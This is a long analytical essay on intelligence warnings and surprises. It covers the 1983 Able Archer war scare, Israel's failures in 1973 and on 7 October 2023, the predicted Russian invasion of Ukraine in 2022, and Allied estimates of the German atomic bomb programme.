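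Miles and the historian Mark Kramer think the idea of a near-war is a myth, and Miles restated the case in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). His most telling evidence is that the Politburo, which held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to his attention. Andropov was ill, and his security staff recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. East German officials knew the exercise's scenario beforehand, and the Stasi's best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers, who listened to NATO's nuclear communications, believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

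Gordievsky claimed to have seen an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. Nobody has found it in the archives. Kramer suggests that KGB agents passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who had been deputy chief of the Soviet general staff, called Gordievsky's stories self-serving falsifications, but Akhromeev also had a reputation to protect. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so Miles relies mostly on allied services and on interviews.

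He also cites the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the general staff immediately accepted his conclusion. Commanders who expected an attack at any moment would probably not have accepted it so quickly, though the episode is weaker evidence of what the general staff would have done if NATO forces had been on alert at the same time.

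Miles had described the Soviet alert as limited steps in individual districts, a customary response to a NATO exercise. Documents published in 2021 make it harder to call the alert routine. According to the NSA report quoted by Perroots, the head of the Soviet air forces, Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, ordered the alert in Poland himself, and it included nuclear preparations. Miles had also argued that the story of a near-war rests directly or indirectly on Gordievsky, but Perroots pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert. The evidence for it came from American intercepts and photographs.

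Other parts of the same volume support the sceptics' view. Gordievsky told his debriefers that he had never believed in the threat and thought the RYAN campaign might be an internal political ploy. US intelligence officials wrote in a reply to Perroots that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture, and suggested that Andropov had encouraged fear of the West to win the army's support for his rise to power. The State Department's editors concluded that the Soviet military undoubtedly reacted differently from previous years, but that the reason remains unclear.

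The dates may also count against the view that the Soviet alert was a panicked reaction to the exercise. The NSA's report dated the exercise to 2–11 November, and Perroots thought it began on the 3rd. A US Air Force after-action report contradicts the earlier starting date, as a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) explains. If the exercise began on the 7th, the alert came five days before it, and Soviet commanders were taking precautions against an event they knew was coming, not panicking at anything NATO did during it. Miles says they lifted the alert on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, which would be strange if they expected a real strike. The board dates the end of the flying ban to 10 November, which weakens that argument slightly.

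The evidence best fits the view that the Soviet air force prepared for a small chance of attack while the political leaders were busy with other things. If so, Ermarth was probably right that the leaders saw no imminent war, but he had too little evidence to be so sure, and he underrated what the air force had done. The danger was that the Americans might have answered the alert with one of their own. KGB analysts had predicted that a Western attack would start from NATO's State Orange alert stage, and the exercise was already simulating that stage.

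The 2021 volume also weakens the claim that the scare turned Reagan towards diplomacy. In December 1988 McFarlane told a US intelligence officer that Gordievsky's reports had not changed the president's policy, because Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. In 2009, however, McFarlane recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. This is hard to believe, because none of the president's daily intelligence briefings during the exercise mentioned the reaction, and the extent of the alert emerged later. Reagan did write in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them.

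The dispute continues in *Unfriendly Exchange* (Lewis, 2026), a review of Michael Dobbs's book *The Six Minute War*. Lewis suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side. In 1962 both governments knew they were in danger, whereas in 1983 the Americans dismissed Soviet expressions of alarm as propaganda. He compares the episode with the autumn of 2022, when some Biden administration officials reportedly put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine at 50–50. Russia did not use them, and Lewis cannot say whether American warnings deterred an attack or whether Washington, like Moscow in 1983, had frightened itself.

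## Israel surprised in 1973 and 2023

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. Fifty years and a day later, on 7 October 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas broke out of Gaza, the territory it governed, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had good evidence before both attacks. According to Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026), Israel had spent decades studying the first surprise, so the second is a test of how much a government can learn from such a failure.

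### The Concept

After the 1973 war the Israeli cabinet set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission (1974) traced the mistaken estimate to two beliefs that analysts in military intelligence called the Concept. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and cripple its airfields. The second was that Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

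The belief about Syria was correct, but it let analysts dismiss evidence from the Golan Heights because of their view of the Egyptian air force. The belief about Egypt would have made sense if President Anwar Sadat had meant to retake all of Sinai at once. He planned a smaller war, in which his troops would cross the Suez Canal, seize a strip about ten kilometres deep and try to hold it under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. This plan did not require him to reach Israel's airfields, and the commission judged that the Concept had become obsolete.

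By early October 1973 the Egyptian and Syrian forces at the front were unprecedented in size and deployment. Israeli analysts explained the Syrian forces as defensive and the Egyptian ones as part of an exercise like those of earlier years. Egypt had hidden its plan from most of its own officers. Two days before the attack, at least 93 per cent of them did not know about it, according to papers from the Agranat inquiry reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. A spy among those officers would have honestly reported that the troops were there for an exercise.

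General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had also promised the army that he could warn it of an all-out war in time to call up the reserves. His directorate was the only organisation in Israel that assessed intelligence, so ministers heard no competing view. Dissent within it was unwelcome. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack. By 5 October Zeira's analysts had begun to have doubts, but their summary that day still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low".

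### The alert of May 1973

Sadat had threatened war for two years. In the spring of 1973 Israeli leaders put the army on an expensive alert, but no attack came. Zeira had thought war unlikely, so the episode strengthened his authority. It also gave commanders a reason to hesitate in October before paying for another mobilisation on similar evidence.

But the absence of an attack in May was weak evidence about October. Sadat might have been bluffing, or he might have postponed an attack because diplomacy was still under way or because Israel was ready. National Security Archive (2013) published a memorandum of 31 May in which the US State Department's intelligence bureau called war "by autumn" a "better than even bet". Its author, Roger Merrick, reasoned that Sadat had run out of political options and would fight to make the great powers intervene. The department's Middle East specialists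 disagreed. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was not alarmed, because Israeli officials kept telling him there was no danger.

In a December 1973 report on their own failure, the American intelligence agencies described the evidence as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", according to the CIA historian Penney (2012) in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. A report of 29 September described a Syrian plan to send at least four divisions across the Golan Heights on a front 80 kilometres wide, and said that brigade commanders already had their orders. An earlier report said that Egypt and Syria would move their forces under the guise of training. Even so, on 4 October the agencies called major fighting unlikely in the immediate future.

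Richard Shryock, who was largely responsible for the review, summed up the analysts' reasoning as a faulty syllogism in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (1977): an Arab attack could only end in disaster, any rational man could see this, and Sadat and the Syrian president were rational men, so they would not attack. But Sadat did not need to win the war if it forced the United States to press Israel for a settlement. Acheson had made the analysts' mistake about Japan in 1941.

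The agencies had recognised this in May, when a National Intelligence Estimate said that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences". Shryock could not explain why the analysts had forgotten it by the autumn, but he thought earlier false alarms had made them less responsive to warnings. Israeli confidence also influenced them, but it rested largely on the same belief in Arab weakness, so the two governments' agreement was little stronger evidence than either opinion alone.

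### What Marwan reported

Ashraf Marwan was an aide to Sadat, the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, and a spy for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. On the night of 5 October 1973 he met the head of Mossad in London. A summary went by telegram to the military secretary of Golda Meir, the prime minister. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* does not name the source, and mentions Marwan only as the official who had arranged to move Egyptian ships and airliners to Libya.

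Marwan said that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day "towards evening", and put the chance at 99 per cent. He left one per cent for the possibility that Sadat would change his mind at the last moment. Sadat had chosen the date on 25 September but told nobody until 2 October, when he informed his war minister, so for that week nobody else could have revealed it. Israel also received warnings that did not depend on knowing the date. Brookings' *Enigma the anatomy of Israel's intelligence failure almost 45 years ago* describes how King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv on the evening of 25 September and told Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack.

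The Mossad officers asked Marwan why Sadat would start a war now. He answered that it made no sense, but that Egyptians expected nothing from diplomacy. He also thought Israel might stop the attack by announcing that it knew the plan, and the head of Mossad suggested considering this. If the announcement had stopped the attack, Marwan's report would have looked like one more false alarm.

At about 4.30 in the morning Zeira told the army that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at two in the afternoon. The army had nine and a half hours, too few for an orderly call-up of the reserves on which Israel's defence depended.

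### Analysis or command?

Marwan's warning is the main reason to regard 1973 as a failure of command as much as of analysis. Israel's leaders knew before the first shot that war was coming, but the army was still badly placed when it began. The commission found that the tanks on the canal were not properly deployed even after the warning, and that the southern commander had received no clear instructions. It also found that General David Elazar, the chief of staff, should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, and a large one by Friday morning at the latest, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

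Elazar maintained that he would have mobilised sooner if he had seen more of the intelligence, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The commission recommended dismissing both him and Zeira but cleared Moshe Dayan, the defence minister. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* records the anger at this. The commission praised Meir for deciding on full mobilisation on the Saturday morning, but she announced her government's resignation nine days after the interim report appeared.

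The argument about command is sound, but it does not excuse the analysts, because a better estimate on the Monday would have given Elazar several more days. Zeira's promise of warning was part of both failures. He could not guarantee notice of a decision that Sadat might keep to himself, and Elazar's staff relied on the promise so completely that they had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

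### What Israel believed about Hamas

The Israeli military published a summary of its inquiry into the 2023 attack in February 2025. Its investigators blamed an assumption that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Intelligence officers considered Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, a pragmatist, and thought that eleven days of fighting in May 2021 had deterred Hamas, according to FDD (2025). They also believed that better living conditions would weaken Hamas's motive for war, and that they would have ample warning if anything changed, according to SBS's *'Complete failure'*.

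Hamas encouraged these beliefs by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared to overrun the army's Gaza Division. Israeli officers took the fighting of May 2021 as evidence that Hamas was deterred, but captured documents and prisoners later showed that it had considered launching its invasion then, according to DW. Two quiet years followed, but Hamas would also have kept quiet if it was preparing an attack.

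### The plan called Jericho Wall

Israeli intelligence had a copy of the Hamas attack plan, about 40 pages long, which it code-named Jericho Wall. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study based largely on press reports and written for an American defence research institute, describes the plan. Hamas would attack on the sabbath or a Jewish holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then storm villages and army bases. The attack of 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a holiday, followed the plan almost exactly.

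In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior commanders that an invasion by Hamas was "the gravest threat" facing the forces defending Israel, but the commanders thought Hamas was incapable of it. Israel had Hamas's invasion plan from 2022, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, or from 2018, according to Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. General Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, did not know the plan existed, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The army had prepared for Hamas to cross the border at up to eight points, but Hamas crossed at more than 60, according to Sasipornkarn's *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (2025).

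Armed groups write many plans that they never carry out, so having a plan does not show that a group has decided to use it. The training should have changed minds. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were practising twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. She called it "a plan designed to start a war". A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary to him. Sentries on the border, many of them young women, saw drills almost every day in the last weeks before the attack and reported that more people were taking part.

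An informant in Gaza told Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Managers set the report aside because they expected to receive more intelligence if an attack were close. But Unit 8200 had stopped covering Gaza at night and at weekends and no longer listened to Hamas's handheld radios, so the lack of further reports was very weak evidence that no attack was coming.

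### The night of 6 October 2023

About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Shin Bet officers discounted this because a similar number of cards had been activated at the same time a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025), which summarises the agency's own inquiry. At 4.30 a.m., about two hours before the attack, the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a small team went south. Halevi and senior officers also discussed the cards, concluded that Hamas was probably holding an exercise, and agreed to return to the subject later.

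The SIM cards alone were weak evidence, but the officers did not need strong evidence to take minor precautions. In October 1973 Elazar was considering whether to mobilise much of the country's workforce, whereas in 2023 the commanders could have woken the border garrisons and sent up aircraft with very little disruption.

The next chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed a committee of experts to review the military's investigations. According to Israel National News, the committee concluded in late 2025 that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise, and it listed the failure to deal with Jericho Wall as a separate cause. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* quotes the committee's finding that army units had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack.

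Zamir then called for a wider inquiry. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, has refused to set up a state commission, whose members the Supreme Court would appoint. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that there was still none on the third anniversary of the attack. The army and Shin Bet have investigated themselves, but no official body has judged the ministers. Hanauer and Connell hold the ministers partly responsible, because they gave priority to Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank at the expense of intelligence collection on Gaza.

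### What Israel had learned from 1973

The Agranat Commission criticised Israel's reliance on a single body to assess intelligence. In response, Israel gave Mossad a research division, and military intelligence set up an office to argue against its own conclusions. The American review of 1973 had also proposed devil's advocates. Yet Hanauer and Connell find that Israeli intelligence had few ways to challenge accepted views, and that neither Mossad nor Shin Bet produced much analysis of threats from Gaza, which again left military intelligence nearly alone in assessing them.

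Israel did not heed the commission's warning against a defence that depended on advance notice. Army Radio's account of the 2025 inquiry, reported in TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe*, describes a firm belief that intelligence would warn of any Palestinian attack. The army had thinned out its troops near Gaza and relied on a $1.5 billion barrier full of sensors. General Roni Numa, whom the army assigned to investigate the failures, faults this reliance on technology in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

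Israeli officers who studied 1973 learned to distrust the Concept, but by 2023 a different belief had replaced it. Two quiet years seemed to confirm this new belief about Hamas. An analyst who has been warned about fixed ideas in general still does not know which of his current ideas is false. Keeping enough troops on the border to counter whatever Hamas was capable of would have protected Israel whichever idea was wrong, but it would have tied down soldiers every year who were wanted elsewhere.

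Many Israelis also blame a loss of cultural knowledge. Military investigators found that officers had become less familiar with Hamas's language, religion and history, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), and Milshtein criticises confidence in technology over cultural understanding. Kissinger similarly attributed the 1973 surprise to the West's inability to understand why Arabs would start an unwinnable war to restore their self-respect. Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* rejects that explanation.

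The successful forecasts support Rezk. Merrick predicted the 1973 war from Sadat's diplomatic position, and the sergeant predicted the 2023 attack from what Hamas units were practising. More Arabic speakers would have helped Israel collect and read such evidence, but the sergeant's report was in Hebrew and officers still dismissed it.

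## Ukraine, 2022: an invasion that was predicted

Early on 24 February 2022, Russian troops crossed into Ukraine from Belarus, Russia and Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine in 2014. American and British officials had been warning of an invasion for nearly four months, first privately and then in public. The French, German and Ukrainian governments mostly did not believe the warnings. The invasion is the clearest recent case in which intelligence services foresaw a rival's major step and warned the people who needed to know, though the same services wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

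### What Washington and London saw

Russia first moved large forces towards Ukraine in the spring of 2021. Current and former US officials told The Intercept (2022) that it then sent most of them home but left some troops and equipment near the border, which would make a second mobilisation quicker. The forces returned in the autumn. British officials noticed that prominent units from the Zapad-21 exercise had stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, 2024). By early November, 90,000 Russian troops were near the border (OPB, *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings*, 2022).

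A government may mass an army only to win concessions, which is how Stalin explained the German divisions of 1941. Analysts therefore looked for preparations that a bluffer would be less likely to make. Pentagon analysts argued that the Russian deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff required. Satellite images showed the supporting units that an army needs to keep fighting, and US officials tracked medical supplies, including blood, on their way to the border. Blood spoils within weeks, and moving it does little to frighten a neighbour. It was strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, because a careful bluffer who knew that the Americans were watching might have sent it anyway.

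Secret reporting covered Russia's plans as well as its forces. US officials say they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained "extraordinary detail". By October 2021 they considered a major attack likely and believed Russia expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours. A US intelligence document from early December put the number of Russian troops in place at 70,000 and forecast that up to 175,000 would be ready for an offensive early in 2022. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, pointed out that the build-up had followed American predictions in November, December and January. Each correct prediction made it less likely that the plans the US had obtained were planted or drawn up only as a contingency.

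Estonia's foreign intelligence service reached a similar view. It estimated Russian strength at more than 150,000 troops and judged that the army would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision" would be needed.

### When Putin decided

Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow in early November 2021 to tell Russian president Vladimir Putin what Washington knew. In his lecture *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, Burns (2023) recalled that Putin and his advisers were "unmoved" and convinced that their chance to dominate Ukraine was slipping away. American officials still said for another three months that they knew of no decision to invade.

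On 1 December Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said in *Remarks to the Press Following NATO Ministerial* (2021) that Washington did not know whether Putin had decided to invade, but that he was putting in place the capacity to do so at short notice. On 7 December Sullivan said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) that the administration still did not believe Putin had decided. Classified CIA reports in December and January said the same.

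Biden went further on 19 January and predicted that Putin would invade. Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, a monograph for the US Army War College, notes that this contradicted the agencies' assessment. New American weapons were about to reach Ukraine, and Gurantz suggests Biden wanted to show that Washington was responding to Russia rather than provoking it. If so, he made the prediction partly for policy reasons, and it is poor evidence that he was a better forecaster than his analysts.

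On 11 February a US broadcaster reported that Washington believed Putin had decided to invade and had told his military. Sullivan denied this in The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022). He said the administration did not believe Putin had made a final decision, then corrected this to "we don't know that he has". He also said that an attack could still begin any day and that Americans should leave Ukraine within 48 hours. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Russia would invade within days, and two days later Blinken said in an interview that the decision was "moving forward".

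The Intercept's sources concluded that Putin had kept his options open until February. The Intercept suggests that such a late decision might explain why his army was so badly prepared. But the army would have been just as unprepared if Putin had decided early without telling his commanders. Andrey Kortunov, who sat on a panel of foreign policy advisers to the Kremlin, said he was shocked by the invasion and that Putin had sidelined the panel. Outside observers describe a small circle of like-minded military and security officials around the president.

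Several former US intelligence officers doubted that Washington could listen to Putin himself. They thought it more likely that the agencies had intercepted other officials, whose number grew as Putin issued orders. That would fit Sullivan's repeated statement that nobody had seen a "go order". Because an order leaves traces that a private decision does not, the American record is good evidence of when Putin gave the order but much weaker evidence of when he made up his mind. In December Russia had demanded that NATO admit no new members and station no forces in its eastern member states, terms so unacceptable that Gurantz thinks Moscow may have meant them to be refused. Together with what Burns heard, this suggests that by the autumn Putin intended to invade unless he got most of what he wanted, though Russian records may one day show otherwise.

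Although American officials had not seen a final decision to invade, and said so plainly, they told allies that an invasion was likely and advised everyone to prepare.

### Why they published

The American and British governments also released intelligence with what Gustafson and his colleagues call remarkable speed and scale. On 3 December the US government published satellite photographs and the forecast of 175,000 troops. On 14 January it accused Russia of sending saboteurs into eastern Ukraine to stage a pretext for war. Eight days later Britain disclosed what it said was a Russian plan to attack Kyiv and depose the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On 2 February American officials described a Russian scheme to film a fake Ukrainian attack.

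Gurantz calls the purpose of the disclosures "counterjustification", meaning trying to deny an opponent a pretext for war. Officials also had to win over allies who remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Washington made this harder by being reluctant at first to share specifics. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, gave NATO a classified presentation on 17 November 2021 that US officials later described as a turning point in allied attitudes.

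The disclosures did not deter Putin, but Gurantz argues that they helped persuade people that he started the war, which even prominent critics of Western support for Ukraine concede. He admits that the invasion alone might have had the same effect. Agencies withheld details to protect their sources, which made the warnings easier to doubt. The policy earned trust because the forecasts came true, but some later American releases about Russia rested on intelligence of only low or medium confidence. One official said that it did not have to be "solid intelligence" as long as Washington got out ahead of Putin. A few public failures would quickly erode the trust gained in February 2022.

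Forecasts of the date were wrong. Officials variously expected an attack on 20 January, on 16 February and before the Winter Olympics closed on 20 February. European sceptics could treat the missed dates as a reason to distrust the source, as Stalin had in 1941, but the warning of an attack was right, and the attack came four days after the last of those dates.

### Why allies did not believe it

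A later head of French military intelligence said the service had followed the build-up closely but was unsure when or how an attack would come. Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, said afterwards that his services had thought the conquest of Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected any attack to wait for better weather. They changed their minds only when intelligence arrived from allies the evening before the invasion. General Eric Vidaud, the head of military intelligence, lost his post within weeks.

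In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said that Russia was ready to attack but had not yet decided to. That was also the American position, but the two sides expected different things to happen next. Shortly before the invasion, Kahl reportedly told Burns that it was not going to happen. He was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began, and according to Der Spiegel special forces had to get him out. Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, later admitted, "We did not believe that the war was coming." War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes his remark alongside similar views from Turkey and the Netherlands.

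The Europeans may have reasoned correctly from a bad starting point. Suppose that the evidence in mid-February was nine times as likely if Putin meant to invade as if he was bluffing. An analyst who had thought the two equally probable would now put the chance of invasion at 90 per cent. One who had started at 5 per cent, because the war would be ruinous for Russia, would reach only about a third:

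(0.05 × 9) / (0.05 × 9 + 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The second analyst could call an invasion unlikely without ignoring any evidence. His mistake was to judge how much harm Putin expected the war to do to Russia by how much it would actually do, an error that Gustafson and his colleagues classify as mirror imaging.

Zelensky had another reason to doubt that Russia would invade, or at least to say he did. He complained to Biden in January that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets, and estimates of the economic damage exceeded $15 billion. He later said that if he had sown chaos before the invasion, people would have fled and the Russians would "devour us". His public calm is therefore weak evidence of what he believed, though an adviser said that Zelensky too thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. The army's commander, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met political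 resistance.

Ukrainian planners also expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where they had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014. They thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion and that the ground there was unsuitable for an offensive. The attack from the north, where Russia had a local advantage of twelve to one, was therefore a tactical surprise, even though Ukraine's allies had publicly predicted the invasion.

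### The forecasters who counted the costs

Academics and think-tank analysts, who had no secret intelligence, were mostly wrong as well. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveyed prominent forecasts from late 2021 to the eve of the war, most of them in English. The overwhelming majority rated a full-scale invasion improbable, usually because Russia would suffer so much from it. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, for example, listed the ways an invasion would hurt Russia and forecast that Putin was "very unlikely" to invade.

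The forecasters were right about how the invasion would hurt Russia, and Putin could have known this. Driedger and Polianskii give two reasons why he went ahead. The first is that his regime had become more willing to accept risk. A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a certain outcome with the same expected value. The second is "misplaced certainty", a false belief that the outcome is predictable and the risks small. Moscow had left large reserves in Western institutions, where governments promptly froze them. It had some reason to expect mild sanctions, because those imposed after 2014 had largely spared Russian oil and gas.

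The evidence for misplaced certainty is stronger than the evidence for growing risk acceptance. Driedger measured the latter pattern only after the invasion, so hindsight may have biased his findings. Some Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade, which suggests they did not think they were gambling. The two researchers acknowledge that they had also thought an invasion unlikely, and that their survey cannot show why some forecasters hedged more than others.

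Ivan Timofeev, who runs a Russian foreign policy think tank and was among the experts who got it wrong, wrote in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict With Ukraine Would Never Happen* (The Moscow Times, 2022) that they had correctly predicted the consequences of an invasion but not the decision to invade. Sherman Kent defended the Cuban estimate in much the same way, writing that no process can foresee a dramatically wrong decision. The scholars had asked whether an invasion would be wise. American and British intelligence asked instead what Russia was preparing to do, and did foresee the decision.

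### The expected fall of Kyiv

The same agencies badly misjudged the war itself. Before the invasion, US officials told reporters that the war might kill 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian ones, and that Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's army fairly quickly. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that his country would last four or five days. Washington reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Kyiv had still not fallen by August 2023, when US officials privately put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

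Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called that "a bad assessment". Gustafson and his colleagues suspect that analysts were overcorrecting for Afghanistan, where the American-backed government had collapsed much faster than expected in August 2021. US intelligence also knew more about Russia than about Ukraine, a common problem when one country is an adversary and the other is a friend.

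In their report *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Phillips O'Brien and Eliot Cohen extend the charge to independent experts, whose judgments they call "wildly at variance with reality." They also say that pessimism about Ukraine restricted the weapons it received before the invasion. This second claim is plausible, but pessimism was not the only cause. Gurantz points out that holding back arms also denied Russia an excuse for war.

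Analysts of the Russian military reply that the Russian army did not fight as anyone had reason to expect. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) cautions against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian power from one bungled campaign, and CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, describes an initial plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander. The army had supplies for only about four days. This is a fair defence of the estimates of Russian strength, but not of the estimates of Ukrainian resistance, which would have been wrong even if Russia had planned better.

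The Americans correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall in days, and the mistake may have helped them make the prediction. Anyone who shared Putin's belief in a quick victory could easily believe that he would try to take the city, whereas the French, who expected a terrible war, could not see why he would start one. But the Americans did not need to share his mistake to predict the invasion, because they had separate reporting that the Russians expected to win in 72 hours. An analyst with that report could have predicted the invasion while expecting it to fail.

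### An easier case than 1941 or 1962

Sullivan himself drew the contrast with Iraq at the February briefing. In 2003 the evidence had concerned intentions and hidden weapons, while in 2022 more than 100,000 troops were in plain view. Commercial satellites and social media let journalists check official claims for themselves. But in September 1962, nobody photographed the part of Cuba where the Soviet missiles were being installed.

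Russia's deception was also poor, unlike Germany's in 1941. Moscow said that its troops were exercising and then that they were leaving, but satellite photographs showed that they had not left. Russia's earlier seizure of Crimea also made a further attack on Ukraine easy to imagine, whereas American analysts in 1962 knew of no earlier case in which Moscow had stationed missiles like those it sent to Cuba outside its own territory.

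Believing the warning also required little of the Americans, who could act on their own estimate by evacuating an embassy, sending anti-tank missiles and briefing their allies. To act on a warning in 1973, Israel would have had to call up much of its workforce, and Ukraine risked an economic panic in 2022.

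## Secret crash programmes: atomic bombs and the race to the Moon

A state can start work on a new weapon in a few closed laboratories, which are easier to hide than the army of more than 100,000 men that Russia could not conceal in 2022. A crash programme is a state effort to get one technology as soon as possible by giving it priority in money, people and materials. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product in its peak year, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an online essay about arms races that one side only imagined. A rival has to find out whether such a programme exists, how much priority it has and when it will deliver the technology. Intelligence services have often been right about one of these questions and badly wrong about another.

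### The German bomb

German scientists were the first to split heavy atoms, and many of the physicists who urged London and Washington to build a bomb were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project, and that the warning helped him speed up his own.

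Compton was right about what German physicists knew. But that same month the German government decided against a full-scale programme. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the same workers and materials. The essay attributes this decision to Hitler. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* says only that by the end of 1942 the Germans thought a bomb project unlikely to succeed. The Germans continued modest reactor research.

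British intelligence recognised this first. One of its sources was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of 1943 British analysts had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, because they could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements too easily and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. When they told the Americans, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the "indirect and negative evidence" did support this view. But he would not accept it as final until someone explained the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

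Groves had a point, since failing to see a programme does not prove that there is none. But the Americans were learning from their own project how enormous the plants had to be, and a service that searches for such plants for months without finding any has strong evidence that they do not exist. Wellerstein thinks the remaining doubt was also convenient, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

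Proof that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb came from Alsos, a team of scientists and officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured papers, interviews and tests of river water that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was apparently not convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and their staff.

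Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that the British already knew in the summer of 1942 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, because heavy water (used in reactors) was being delivered to scattered sites, and that telling Washington might have prevented the atomic age. This is hard to believe. American research was also scattered among universities then, so the deliveries could equally have come at the start of a serious programme. Much better evidence failed to persuade Groves eighteen months later.

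Heisenberg made the opposite mistake. When asked during the war whether the Americans could have an atomic weapon, he answered that it was "extremely unlikely, but not impossible", because he could not imagine that they had already made the huge industrial effort it required. Both men were mirror imaging, since Compton assumed that the Germans would try because the Americans were trying, and Heisenberg doubted that the Americans had succeeded at something Germany thought too difficult.

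### The missing papers

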